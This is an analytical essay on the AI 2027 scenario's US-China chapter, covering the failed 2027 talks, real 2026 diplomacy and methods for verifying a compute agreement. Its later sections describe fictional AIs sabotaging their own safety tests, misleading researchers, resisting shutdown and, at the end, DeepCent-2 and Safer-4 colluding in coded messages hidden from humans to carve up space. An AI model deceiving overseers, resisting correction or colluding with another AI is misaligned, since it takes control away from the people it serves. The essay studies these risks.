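If OpenBrain's rivals refused the takeover, OpenBrain would have a weaker model and only twice DeepCent's compute. The United States would then have more reason to want a truce, and China would have less to fear. The takeover therefore frightens China into asking for a slowdown, but it also makes the United States confident enough to do without one.

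The takeover also concentrates power to a degree that would worry any foreign government. It puts half the world's AI compute under an enlarged Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, who oversees the committee. Some members fantasise about using the AIs to take over the world. To make plotting harder, every member can read the logs of everyone else's conversations with the models, but this would not reassure Beijing.

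### The talks and "We win, they lose"

By December, Chinese leaders fear that the United States will build an insurmountable lead. They want both countries to slow down and are considering war if that doesn't happen. China was preparing to invade Taiwan anyway, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips. But an invasion would only stop new chips from reaching OpenBrain, and with superintelligence a few months away, the chips OpenBrain already has matter more. China would have to attack datacentres on American soil to destroy those. Since August, the Pentagon has had its own plan to strike Chinese datacentres.

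The diplomats discuss five options:

- They could do nothing.
- They could go to war.
- They could pause AI development.
- They could merge their research into one international project. The scenario's models are CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Intelsat, the consortium that ran the first international communications satellites.
- They could set up an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would monitor whether AIs are aligned and whether they have dangerous uses.

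Engineers on both sides have been working on ways to enforce such agreements and think these methods might work. The AI Futures Project blames politics for the failure. Neither government wants to be seen as giving in, and neither is convinced that the technical checks can guarantee the other's honesty. The two governments end up with the first option. The United States then tightens its export controls and requires all chips to carry tamper-resistant devices that, among other things, report their location.

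In February 2028 Safer-3 offers the President a similar choice. If the United States holds back its AIs while China deploys its own, China will gain an overwhelming advantage. If the United States races, it may eventually be able to defeat China militarily or destroy it from within, but China might notice and go to war first, possibly with nuclear weapons. A compromise would give each side most of what it wants and leave more time to be careful. Safer-3 also recommends care because it isn't sure that people could keep control of its successors.

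The President consults his advisers and the committee and chooses to race. AI 2027 calls this strategy "We win, they lose", a phrase it takes from the investor Marc Andreessen. The President reasons that China may not fight, and that if it does, the two sides can probably make a deal before the war turns nuclear. DeepCent-1 gives Chinese leaders similar arguments. Both countries set up special economic zones where AIs can build a robot economy without the usual permits, and OpenBrain starts buying car factories to convert. This makes a later agreement harder, since it would have to limit robots as well as research.

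### Why the stronger side's promises are worth little

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the Stanford political scientist James Fearon, may offer a better explanation for the failed talks. War is destructive, so two governments should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they sometimes don't, according to Fearon, is that leaders hide how strong or determined they are. Another is the commitment problem. A side that is gaining power can promise to be generous later, but once it is stronger, nobody will be able to hold it to that promise. The declining side knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. This can happen even when both sides are rational and well informed.

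A small example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose that influence over the world is worth 100 points this year and 300 points in all later years combined, and that a war now would give the winner all 400. China has a 40% chance of winning a war now, but only a 10% chance next year if the United States keeps building better AI. Each side loses 20 points if they fight.

| Outcome | China gets | The United States gets |
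|---|---|---|
| War now | 140 (40% of 400, minus 20) | 220 (60% of 400, minus 20) |
| Peace with no way to enforce promises | At most 110 (100 this year, 10 later) | At least 290 |
| An enforceable deal, for example | 160 | 240 |

Both countries would do better with the deal in the last row than with a war. But the United States can hand over at most 100 points this year, so at least 60 of China's 160 would have to come later. By then China could expect only 10 points from fighting (10% of 300, minus 20), and the United States would have no reason to give it more than that. China can foresee this, so it expects at most 110 points from the deal. It attacks because it expects 140 from a war now.

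A slowdown would avoid this problem. If neither side's AI improves, China will still have a 40% chance of winning a war next year, so fighting would still be worth 100 points to it (40% of 300, minus 20). The United States would have to keep taking that threat into account, whatever it had promised. This gives Chinese leaders a good reason to ask for a slowdown rather than money or a share in the benefits of American AI.

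As it stands, the example predicts a war, but the story has none, probably because of the damage fighting would do. If the risk of nuclear retaliation raises the damage China expects from 20 points to 160, war is worth nothing to it. The United States can then offer nothing and still have peace, which is how the talks end. The President can't be sure that China expects so much damage, and Chinese leaders have good reason to sound ready for war whether or not they are. He hears their vague threats in February and bets that they are bluffing.

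This explains the failure better than the reasons in the story do. Fear of losing face is a weak reason, because governments can hide their concessions. John F. Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 by secretly promising to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Distrust of the technical checks is a stronger reason, but better checks would solve only part of the problem. Inspectors could tell China at once that OpenBrain had resumed training, but they couldn't stop OpenBrain from pulling ahead with five times the compute.

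The race ending also fits Fearon's account. In that ending, the President rejects China's offer of a pause because the United States is winning, and neither pride nor the quality of the checks comes up.

Lack of time may be as large an obstacle as any of these. The talks that produced the first limits on American and Soviet nuclear missiles lasted two and a half years. The diplomats in *AI 2027* have about a month, during which each side's AIs make years of progress.

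### Is Beijing racing to superintelligence?

In the story, the Chinese leader has been fully committed to the race since mid-2026. The real Chinese government seems to have had other priorities that year. According to *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary from the Brookings think tank, Chinese authorities appear to judge success in AI by how quickly it spreads through the economy. Their "AI Plus" policy supports companies that use AI in science, industry and consumer products. For most of these purposes, a model a few months behind the best is good enough.

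The best evidence for this view is that the Chinese authorities stopped their own companies from buying American chips. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a powerful chip one step below the company's best. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but by mid-May 2026 none of them had bought any. Brookings wrote that Chinese AI companies would have been delighted to have more American compute.

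A government that expected superintelligence within two years would be very unlikely to turn down these chips. China seems to be betting that it has time to build its own chip industry. It made a similar choice with payment cards in the early 2000s, when it refused to license Visa and Mastercard for domestic payments so that a Chinese network could grow. Mastercard did not process its first domestic transaction there until 2024.

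But this is an inference from industrial policy, since the commentary cites no Chinese official rejecting AGI. The inference also dates from June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Chinese leaders could change their minds quickly, as the fictional General Secretary does. He distrusts software companies until hawks in his party persuade him that he can't ignore the race.

Beijing could also fear an American superintelligence without wanting one of its own. Its chip policy would strengthen that fear if AI advanced quickly. Huawei hopes to match TSMC's future 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031, far too late for a crisis in 2027 or 2028. China would then badly want a slowdown but have little to offer in exchange. The bigger difficulty is that the July 2028 treaty requires China to have its own superintelligence.

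### The real gap, and the chips

The AI Futures Project estimated in August that China was about six months behind and had 12% of the world's compute, close to what the scenario predicted for 2026. Brookings also described Chinese models as months behind. DeepSeek's V4 model, which runs on Huawei's chips, came close to the frontier. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending the administration's chip policy at the time.

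The two-month gap of late 2027 is a prediction that depends heavily on the theft of Agent-2. If China remained six months behind, OpenBrain could spend three months replacing Agent-4 and still be three months ahead. The President would have much less reason to take other companies' chips, and American diplomats would negotiate with a clear lead. Judging by the race ending, they would probably refuse a slowdown then too.

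American export policy has been less consistent than in the story, where Washington only tightens it. In April 2025 the Commerce Department blocked the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. In July it reversed itself, but Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the chip. The H200 decision followed in December. Brookings suggested that, because of the H20 affair, Beijing expected the United States to cut off supply again if Chinese companies came to depend on the H200.

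This is a commitment problem like the one in the failed talks. Washington can offer chips today but can't bind itself to keep selling them, so Beijing turns down a trade that would help its companies now. Relaxing export controls in return for a slowdown would be an obvious concession for American negotiators to offer, but it is less attractive if China doesn't want to rely on the chips.

Chinese companies still use American chips by renting them in other countries. Brookings thought the scale was marginal, but the Commerce Department was worried enough to issue a new rule on 16 November 2026. Overseas datacentres that serve companies in China and several other countries now have to identify their end users, as Tang reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia,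 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted. A few days later Bessent confirmed that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy and said there had been few orders.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The new rule came out on the day Trump left for his third meeting of the year with Xi Jinping. Serious diplomacy on AI had started at their May summit in Beijing, after which the two countries agreed to set up a government dialogue. The US Trade Representative said chip controls weren't a major topic there.

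On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that Bessent kept chip controls out of the talks. Days later, when Xi visited Washington, the two governments announced the dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. They committed to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

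The two governments used different terms for the AI safety channel. The White House said the leaders had agreed to the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese State Council's statement calls the channel the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue"; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements.

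Two months later, public statements still hadn't explained who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't launch major military operations by itself. The agreement extends one from November 2024, in which Joe Biden and Xi said that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent stressed that the new agreement had nothing to do with the competition over AI, in which he wanted American companies to keep their lead.

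The two governments could probably agree because none of the 2026 agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. A country that warns its rival about a rogue AI, or keeps a human in charge of missile strikes, loses little if the other side breaks the agreement. Fearon's theory predicts something like this, since it expects states to agree easily on measures that don't affect the balance of power and to deadlock on those that would fix it in place.

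The two leaders' positions in Shenzhen also resembled those in the scenario, in that the country behind in AI wanted restraint and the country ahead did not. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on its risks and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Still, Xi gave up nothing by making this appeal, and it isn't evidence that he would let American inspectors into a Chinese datacentre.

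Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that Trump assured Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump meant it as a compliment to both of them, but it also implies that the promise might not outlast their time in power. An AI agreement would have to survive a change of president by January 2029.

### Would Beijing cheat?

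Many Americans doubt that China would keep a deal. In his review for MIRI, Max Harms expected both governments to cheat. China is likely to start with less compute, so it has more to gain from a secret project, and it has no free press to expose one. Chinese companies have repeatedly gotten around American controls by renting chips abroad. American officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

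Evading export controls is less damning than breaking a treaty, because the controls are American rules that China never agreed to. Beijing can also cite the H20 chip as proof that Washington changes the rules when it suits. Each government has reason to expect the other to back out of a deal, which makes a binding slowdown hard to reach even if neither plans to cheat.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, accepted much of this. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he wrote that binding agreements "with real teeth" were probably impossible for now. He proposed "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer out of self-interest, whatever the other does. The two countries would compare ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or escaping human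 control.

Sheehan's plan doesn't require either government to trust the other's intentions. The Americans can't rely on Chinese officials' word that they take a risk seriously, but a detailed conversation will often reveal whether those officials have thought about the problem. Without such contact, each side will assume that the other is ignoring safety, and will race harder.

He would share a technique, even with an adversary, if it made a model much safer and only slightly more capable. His example was a 25% gain in safety for a 2% gain in capability. But he didn't want China to trade promises about safety for looser chip controls, because he thought a government doing safety work as a favour to another would do it badly.

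These steps would not have stopped the race of December 2027, because they leave both sides free to build superintelligence. Sheehan himself said that they might prove insufficient. But they could have helped with the misalignment of DeepCent's AI. In January 2028 DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned but can't slow down to find out. Hundreds of experts claim to have a quick solution, and the Chinese leadership gives in to wishful thinking and orders DeepCent to use one of them. It fails, and DeepCent-2 ends up misaligned.

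By December 2027, OpenBrain has a training method that works, which it has just used to make Safer-2. Nobody in the story suggests sharing it with China. If OpenBrain had shared it, DeepCent-2 might have been loyal to China, and the treaty of July 2028 would have been a bargain between two AIs that each worked for their own government. American hawks would rightly object that an AI that does what Beijing wants is more useful to Beijing. A President who had chosen "We win, they lose" would probably agree with them, but by not sharing the method he would accept a greater risk that neither government controls the Chinese AI.

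## How the scenario says a deal could be verified

If the US and China agreed to slow down, each government would wonder whether the other was still secretly training stronger models. In an appendix to AI 2027, the AI Futures Project says the checks must be impossible to evade because neither side trusts the other. The appendix covers four methods: spying from outside, switching chips off under inspection, attaching monitoring devices to the chips, and questioning officials with an AI lie detector.

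*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into two checks. A government has to confirm that the computing its rival declares is within the rules, and that the rival has no large undeclared computing projects. A method that works very well for one check can be useless for the other.

### Spying from outside

The American and Chinese intelligence agencies could use spies, satellites and hacking to see whether the other country is coordinating a large training run. They don't need anyone's permission to do this, and both countries already fund them. Satellites can find a large datacentre, but they can't tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. An agency needs a source inside the project or a way into its network to find that out.

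The AI Futures Project considers this the most vulnerable of the four methods, because a country might succeed in keeping a training run secret. Spying is also harder than usual in December 2027. By then OpenBrain and DeepCent have extreme security, and the two countries' hackers have reached a deadlock.

An intelligence agency that catches the other side cheating may be unable to prove it publicly without exposing its source. Even so, IFP expects intelligence agencies to play a large part in any deal that governments make before better verification tools are ready. It wants them to track foreign AI chips as they already track nuclear material to help the International Atomic Energy Agency.

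### Switching the chips off

Under a compute moratorium, both countries stop using their AI chips, and each sends inspectors to the other's datacentres to check that the chips are off. The inspectors don't need to see models or code, so the visits expose few secrets. The AI Futures Project calls this the most reliable solution because it is simple.

It would also be extremely expensive. By late 2027 many businesses rely on AI workers, which they would lose overnight. The two governments could exempt the chips that serve customers, but someone would have to check that those chips weren't doing research, so the inspection would no longer be simple.

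Inspectors can only visit datacentres they know about. Each side would assume the other had a few hidden clusters, so the value of a moratorium depends on how much those clusters could achieve.

### A guard attached to every chip

With hardware-enabled mechanisms, the chips can keep running. The United States and China each register their most advanced AI chips with the other, and devices attached to the chips report on what the chips are doing. The fictional AIs' plan resembles flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a design that researchers have developed with funding from ARIA, a British government research agency.

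*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor. Several AI chips can also share one enclosure and one guarantee processor.

The guarantee processor needs access to enough of the AI chip's work to check whether it follows the rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers an "interlock" design that puts the processor on the path of data entering and leaving the chip. A single chip reveals little about a training run that uses thousands of them, so the guarantee processors also exchange authenticated messages so that together they can account for the whole job.

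Each processor holds a private key, a secret number it uses to sign statements. It might sign a statement that a training run stayed below an agreed size. The other government can check the signature without seeing the model or the data.

The guarantee processor can also enforce rules by blocking certain kinds of work on the chip. The rules are in its software, so the two countries can change them without replacing any hardware. This matters when AI is changing quickly, since a rule written for the models of December 2027 might make no sense six months later. But a country that could change the rules alone would control its rival's chips. For a treaty, the processor would have to reject any update not signed by both governments. Baker and colleagues recommended a similar safeguard, requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

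If sensors detect an attempt to open or interfere with the enclosure, the device erases the secrets inside, including the private key. It can then no longer sign anything, and the other side notices that a registered chip has stopped reporting. The device can also be designed to destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses in it. This prevents a cheater from using the chip, but a false alarm could ruin very expensive equipment.

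The fictional AIs are fairly confident that such a scheme would work, but only if each country helps to design the devices, supervises their installation and sends inspectors regularly. China would be installing a device in its most secret datacentre that could observe and block its AI research. If American engineers designed it alone, Chinese officials would fear that it copied their models or contained a hidden off switch. Americans would have similar worries about a Chinese design, and would also fear that it let Chinese violations go undetected.

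Even if both sides agree on a design, the factory might make something different. Engineers need a reliable way to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches the agreed plans, which Baker and colleagues listed as an unsolved problem. Both sides also have to watch the installation, since a seal protects only what was inside when it was closed. A government using FlexHEG therefore still has to let foreign engineers into its datacentres, but FlexHEG can limit how much they learn there.

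The AIs' confidence deserves some suspicion, because Safer-1 is misaligned, DeepCent-1 probably is too, and an AI with its own goals has an interest in how people build the device that will restrain it. Human engineers would need to check the plan themselves and would have only weeks to do it. By July 2028 the two AIs have settled on a stricter approach, using chips that run only Consensus-1.

### Questioning officials

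The last method is to ask officials whether their country is breaking the treaty and have an AI judge whether they are lying. Today's lie detectors don't work well, but the AI Futures Project thinks superhuman AI researchers might solve the problem. OpenBrain's lie detector can't be used instead, since the company trained it on an AI's lies.

The equipment would cost little compared with a datacentre. The main difficulty is that politicians don't want working lie detectors to become common, because they sometimes need to lie. Many people would also be sceptical of the new lie detectors, because earlier ones were worthless as security. Baker and colleagues also warned that governments could abuse the technology.

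Even a perfect lie detector would reveal only what an official believes. An official who knows nothing about a secret project will truthfully deny that it exists. The problem is worse when AIs do the research, because few people need to know about a project and those few may depend on the AIs for information about it. Agent-4 misled OpenBrain's leaders about its research for weeks, and they would have passed a lie detector test about it.

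### What a hidden 5% could do

None of the four methods can rule out a hidden stock of chips. The AI Futures Project argues that this is tolerable in the short run, because a cluster with 5% of a country's previous compute would do research only about 5% as fast. In the story, AI researchers are plentiful, but they need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas.

The table shows the progress this rule implies for a secret project with hidden stocks of different sizes. Progress is measured in months of research at the speed before the moratorium.

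| Share of former compute in secret use | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3 | 6 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 3.6 | 6 | 12 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 7.2 | 12 | 24 |

At 5% of normal speed, a secret project makes 18 days' worth of progress in a year. In the story, OpenBrain reaches superintelligence four months after the December talks and DeepCent in about six. At the slower rate, the same work would take OpenBrain almost seven years and DeepCent about ten. If the rule holds, a moratorium in December 2027 would have delayed superintelligence for much of a decade, even if both sides cheated somewhat.

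Over several years, a difference in how much compute each side hides starts to matter. If one country secretly runs 10% of its compute and the other only 2%, the first gains about one month on the second every year. After two years it is two months ahead, which was OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent in September 2027. The AI Futures Project accepts this and writes that, in the long run, the advantage would go to the country better at smuggling and gathering intelligence.

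The same percentage also represents different amounts of compute in each country. OpenBrain has half the world's AI compute by then, so 5% of its stock is 2.5% of the world's total. DeepCent has 10%, so 5% of its stock is only 0.5%. China would have to hide a quarter of its chips to match a secret American project that used 5% of OpenBrain's. A treaty between the two countries would not cover chips in other countries, which make up about 20% of the world's total.

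The AI Futures Project worries less about hidden chips if the declared ones keep running under monitoring. It argues that a small secret datacentre can't compete with large monitored ones, even if the monitored ones start with safer, less capable AIs. This is true only if the treaty lets the monitored datacentres do research faster than the secret one. If a country declares 95% of its chips and may use a tenth of those for research, the permitted project progresses at 9.5% of the old speed and stays ahead of a secret project at 5%. But the appendix's example of a violation is "pushing the capabilities frontier". If the treaty bans all such research, the permitted project makes no progress and the secret one eventually passes it. An agreement to stop AI progress therefore needs much better detection of hidden chips than an agreement to slow it.

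The rule that 5% of the compute gives 5% of the speed could also be wrong, because a project that loses most of its chips might drop its least useful experiments first. If research speed rose only with the square root of compute, a project with 5% of its chips would work at 22% of its old speed. It would make 2.7 months' worth of progress in one year and more than 13 months' worth in five.

Better algorithms are a bigger problem, because they let the same chips do more. If a secret project doubled its efficiency every year, it might work at 5% of the old speed in the first year, then 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. In five years it would make almost 19 months' worth of progress, instead of the three months' worth it would make at a constant 5%. This doubling rate is invented, but it may be too low for this story. In February 2028 OpenBrain's progress multiplier is 200, and 5% of that is 10, so a secret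 project at that pace would make ten years of ordinary algorithmic progress in a year. Progress can't accelerate like this forever, since good ideas get harder to find, but the simple rule ignores the acceleration entirely.

A draft agreement that MIRI published in 2025 would limit the size of training runs and require countries to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. It would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient, so that small clusters stay weak. MIRI thought these measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them immediately, but that advances in AI could undermine them. By December 2027 in the scenario, AI has advanced for two more years.

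Finally, the hidden-compute argument is about who wins the race to build better AI, so it gives little reassurance about an AI that is already dangerous. Chips can run models as well as improve them, and with 5% of its chips OpenBrain could still run about 25,000 of Agent-4's half a million copies. Some dangers also need no further research. When researchers ask Safer-3 for the most dangerous thing it could do, it gives a plan for an artificial organism that would probably destroy the biosphere.

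### What is ready now

Real researchers have been working on the same methods, and on a few that the story leaves out. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and described six approaches, which they call layers:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips, a group in which they include FlexHEG
- sensors that measure things like a datacentre's power use
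- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- spying by intelligence agencies

The power sensors work together with spot checks. Inspectors rerun part of a declared job on computers both sides trust and see whether they get the same result. They then compare the power that all the declared jobs should have used with the power the datacentre drew. A large difference would mean the chips had also done undeclared work.

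The six layers are largely independent, so a state that evades one may still be caught by another. Baker and colleagues concluded that a full version of any layer could verify compliance by itself. But they warned that states could probably get around the layers that rely on hardware until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblowers and interviews are closer to ready because they need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

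In the scenario, a whistleblower exposes Agent-4 in October 2027, which suggests that whistleblowing could help verify a deal. It would probably become less effective each month after that, because as AIs take over the research, a secret project needs fewer people, leaving fewer who could report it.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that governments couldn't yet verify rules on datacentre computing but could after about five years of serious effort. Their plan needs new monitoring hardware in the datacentres and a separate datacentre, checked by both sides, where computers can analyse the results without revealing secrets. To be cautious, they assumed that algorithms will improve rapidly and that companies will be able to train large models across many small sites, so inspectors would have to cover small datacentres too.

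Five years from the report's publication in July 2025 would be mid-2030, but a year after publication the serious effort had hardly begun. In August 2026 IFP counted barely 50 people in the world working on technical verification, a figure it called optimistic. None of the main technologies was mature. One obstacle is that researchers need advanced hardware that they can take apart and attack. A single top AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and a good test cluster perhaps tens of millions. These sums are small for a government or a large AI company, but they cover only testing. Equipping all the world's large datacentres would cost far more.

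The AIs in the story do years of research in a month, so they could shorten the five years considerably by designing the devices and looking for flaws much faster than 50 people can. But they couldn't make a suspicious government accept the result any faster, and factories and inspectors would still need time.

One option on the diplomats' list in December 2027, pooling resources in a joint project such as a "CERN for AI", would be easier to check. Harack and colleagues thought that countries could already verify such an agreement, because scientists from every member country would work on the project and see what it does. Their presence wouldn't show a government that its partner had no second project elsewhere.

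### Sending inspectors into the labs

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2026, argued that governments don't need to wait for any of this technology. It proposed "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around the datacentres, question staff, and read internal messages, code and records of how the company uses its chips. AI companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes. To find hidden projects, the two governments would demand production and sales figures from the few companies that make advanced chips and compare these figures with the chips they can see.

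According to the commentary, letting inspectors in would add little to the risk of exposing the company's secrets, because foreign governments can steal them anyway through hacking, bribery or coercion. The commentary also points out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

This argument is strong for the companies of 2026, because labs still depend on human staff whose work an inspector can follow, and an inspector who looks at the largest computing jobs would see most of what matters. IFP partly agrees, but thinks governments wanting a reliable deal today would have to rely on intrusive measures like large-scale inspections or switching datacentres off.

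The argument is weaker for December 2027. OpenBrain and DeepCent are much harder to steal from by then, so letting inspectors in would give away secrets that the other side couldn't otherwise get. The inspectors also couldn't keep up with hundreds of thousands of AIs that work far faster than people, so they would need AIs to read the records for them, as the commentary suggests. IFP describes a version of this in which a trusted AI examines the other side's secret data, reports only whether it found a violation, and then loses its memory of everything else. But in December 2027 the two countries have no AI that both trust, and the Americans have just caught their best model lying to researchers who had complete access to it.

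Chip counting is more reliable, because chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories. The count would be less certain for chips sold years earlier. The AI Futures Project later made estimates for this problem in Plan A.

### Tracking where chips are

In the story, the only verification technology anyone adopts after the talks is location tracking, which the United States imposes on its own. The real United States is moving towards a narrower version a year earlier than in the story.

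The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department set rules for keeping track of advanced AI chips after export, either by locating the chips or by monitoring inventories. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure has a good chance of passing, but it wasn't yet law on 4 December.

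As drafted, the act allows checks through facility inspections, written statements from companies, or signals from the chips. The strictest version would require chips to answer a "ping" from a computer whose location is known. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within a thousandth of a second of the ping must come from less than 150 kilometres away.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing.

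On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require location software from "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, but gave no starting date. The software, Fleet Intelligence, already covered more than 100,000 datacentre chips. It uses server data and communication delays to estimate a chip's location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, put the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

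An accuracy of 20 miles is enough for export controls, which need to tell Singapore from Shanghai. It isn't enough to identify a building, and a chip's location doesn't show what it is computing. The number of chips involved is also still small compared with AI 2027, where OpenBrain alone has the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s in late 2025.

The larger problem for a treaty is that the tracking lets Washington see where American chips have gone abroad but gives Beijing no information about chips in the United States. It also doesn't cover the chips that Huawei makes. The tracking may even make a later agreement harder. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, and Chinese officials who already suspect that American chips are used to spy on them will be harder to persuade that a jointly designed monitor is safe. Still, engineers would learn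 from running a tracking system on hundreds of thousands of chips, and a treaty could use the same methods if both countries had access to the results.

### Is the obstacle technical or political?

The AI Futures Project writes that the main problem in December 2027 is "not technical but political". This is largely right for a complete halt. Inspectors can check that a known datacentre is off with existing technology, and the hidden chips would take years to produce a superintelligence if research speed follows compute. The governments would only need to be willing to accept what they would lose by halting and to let the inspectors in.

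But a halt is the most expensive option, and few politicians would choose it if they could slow down dangerous research and keep the rest of AI running. That narrower agreement depends on verification devices that nobody had finished building in 2026. In the scenario, the evidence that such devices would work is mostly the AIs' own confidence, so the two governments' doubts are at least partly technical.

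Verification technology also affects which deals are politically possible. Harack and colleagues give the example of the late Cold War, when better ways to verify missiles widened the range of agreements leaders could consider and helped produce the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. IFP likewise argues that without better tools for AI, "pacing" could turn out to mean a pause. If the United States and China had spent 2026 and 2027 testing monitors together, their diplomats could have offered a deal in December that required much smaller sacrifices. The President might still have refused it, believing that the United States was about to win.

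## The treaty the two AIs negotiate in July 2028

By the summer of 2028, both governments leave most of the thinking in negotiations to their AIs. At a summit in June, the AIs steer both sides while the diplomats observe the usual formalities. Some of the American delegates wear earpieces so that Safer-4 can advise them, and the Chinese delegates have custom laptops connected to DeepCent-2.

Chinese leaders didn't fully trust DeepCent's models at first, but DeepCent-2 has won their trust. It is better than people at everything, including persuasion. It works inside the military, advises the government, and has produced a lot of convincing evidence that it is trustworthy.

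### The June summit

Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be loyal. American diplomats tell their Chinese counterparts this and say they can prove it if China lets them examine the model's weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then offer tests, designed by Safer-4, that China could run in its own datacentres. China has older models build and run the tests, and the results indicate that DeepCent-2 is aligned. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, and ask how long it has been in charge of security at China's datacentres. The talks make no progress after that.

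A test is worth little if the AI taking it controls the computers. For a reliable test, China would have needed machines that DeepCent-2 had never managed, and people able to check the older models' work. But a Chinese diplomat could have raised a similar doubt about Safer-4. AIs wrote most of its tests and most of its safety case, the argument that it is safe to use. OpenBrain's researchers know that if they made a mistake, they won't find out until it is too late. Their evidence is still better than China's, because it goes back to Safer-2, whose reasoning people could read. To Chinese officials, though, both governments appear to be vouching for AIs they can no longer supervise.

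The AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, in which Agent-4 resists its shutdown, gives more detail on how a Chinese AI might exploit this. The US publishes test results suggesting that Agent-4 is misaligned. Chinese researchers ask their own model to help interpret the results, and it nudges them towards doubt. Many conclude that the Americans condemned Agent-4 because it didn't support American hegemony. Chinese leaders find this easy to believe, since they already think the US wants to dominate the world.

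Real Chinese leaders have at least heard of the danger of losing control of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping telling a forum that year that people must keep improving "measures to forestall loss of control". Before the two governments' talks in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, urged them to discuss the same risk. A government used to such discussions might take a warning about its own model more seriously. But Xi was describing a general danger, whereas the Americans in the scenario are accusing a particular system that China's armed forces depend on, and they would gain the most if China switched it off.

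### DeepCent-2's offer

In July, without China's knowledge, DeepCent-2 offers Safer-4 a deal. It admits, in a way it could easily deny, that it is completely misaligned. For example, its published writing might include euphemisms and hints that Safer-4 would understand but people couldn't verify. It wants to accumulate power, compute and the kinds of information that helped it solve tasks in training. Ideally it would do interesting research forever and gradually colonise the stars for resources. It sees the Chinese population as an annoying obstacle and asks what Safer-4 will give it in return.

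Safer-4 replies that its own training succeeded. It expects to help the Americans one day fill the universe with colonies for themselves and their allies, although the Americans aren't yet ambitious enough to want this. The two AIs quickly agree on terms. The American side is stronger, so Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 cares little about Earth and will let Safer-4 do almost anything there. In exchange for a few percent more of space, it will also help turn China into an American puppet state.

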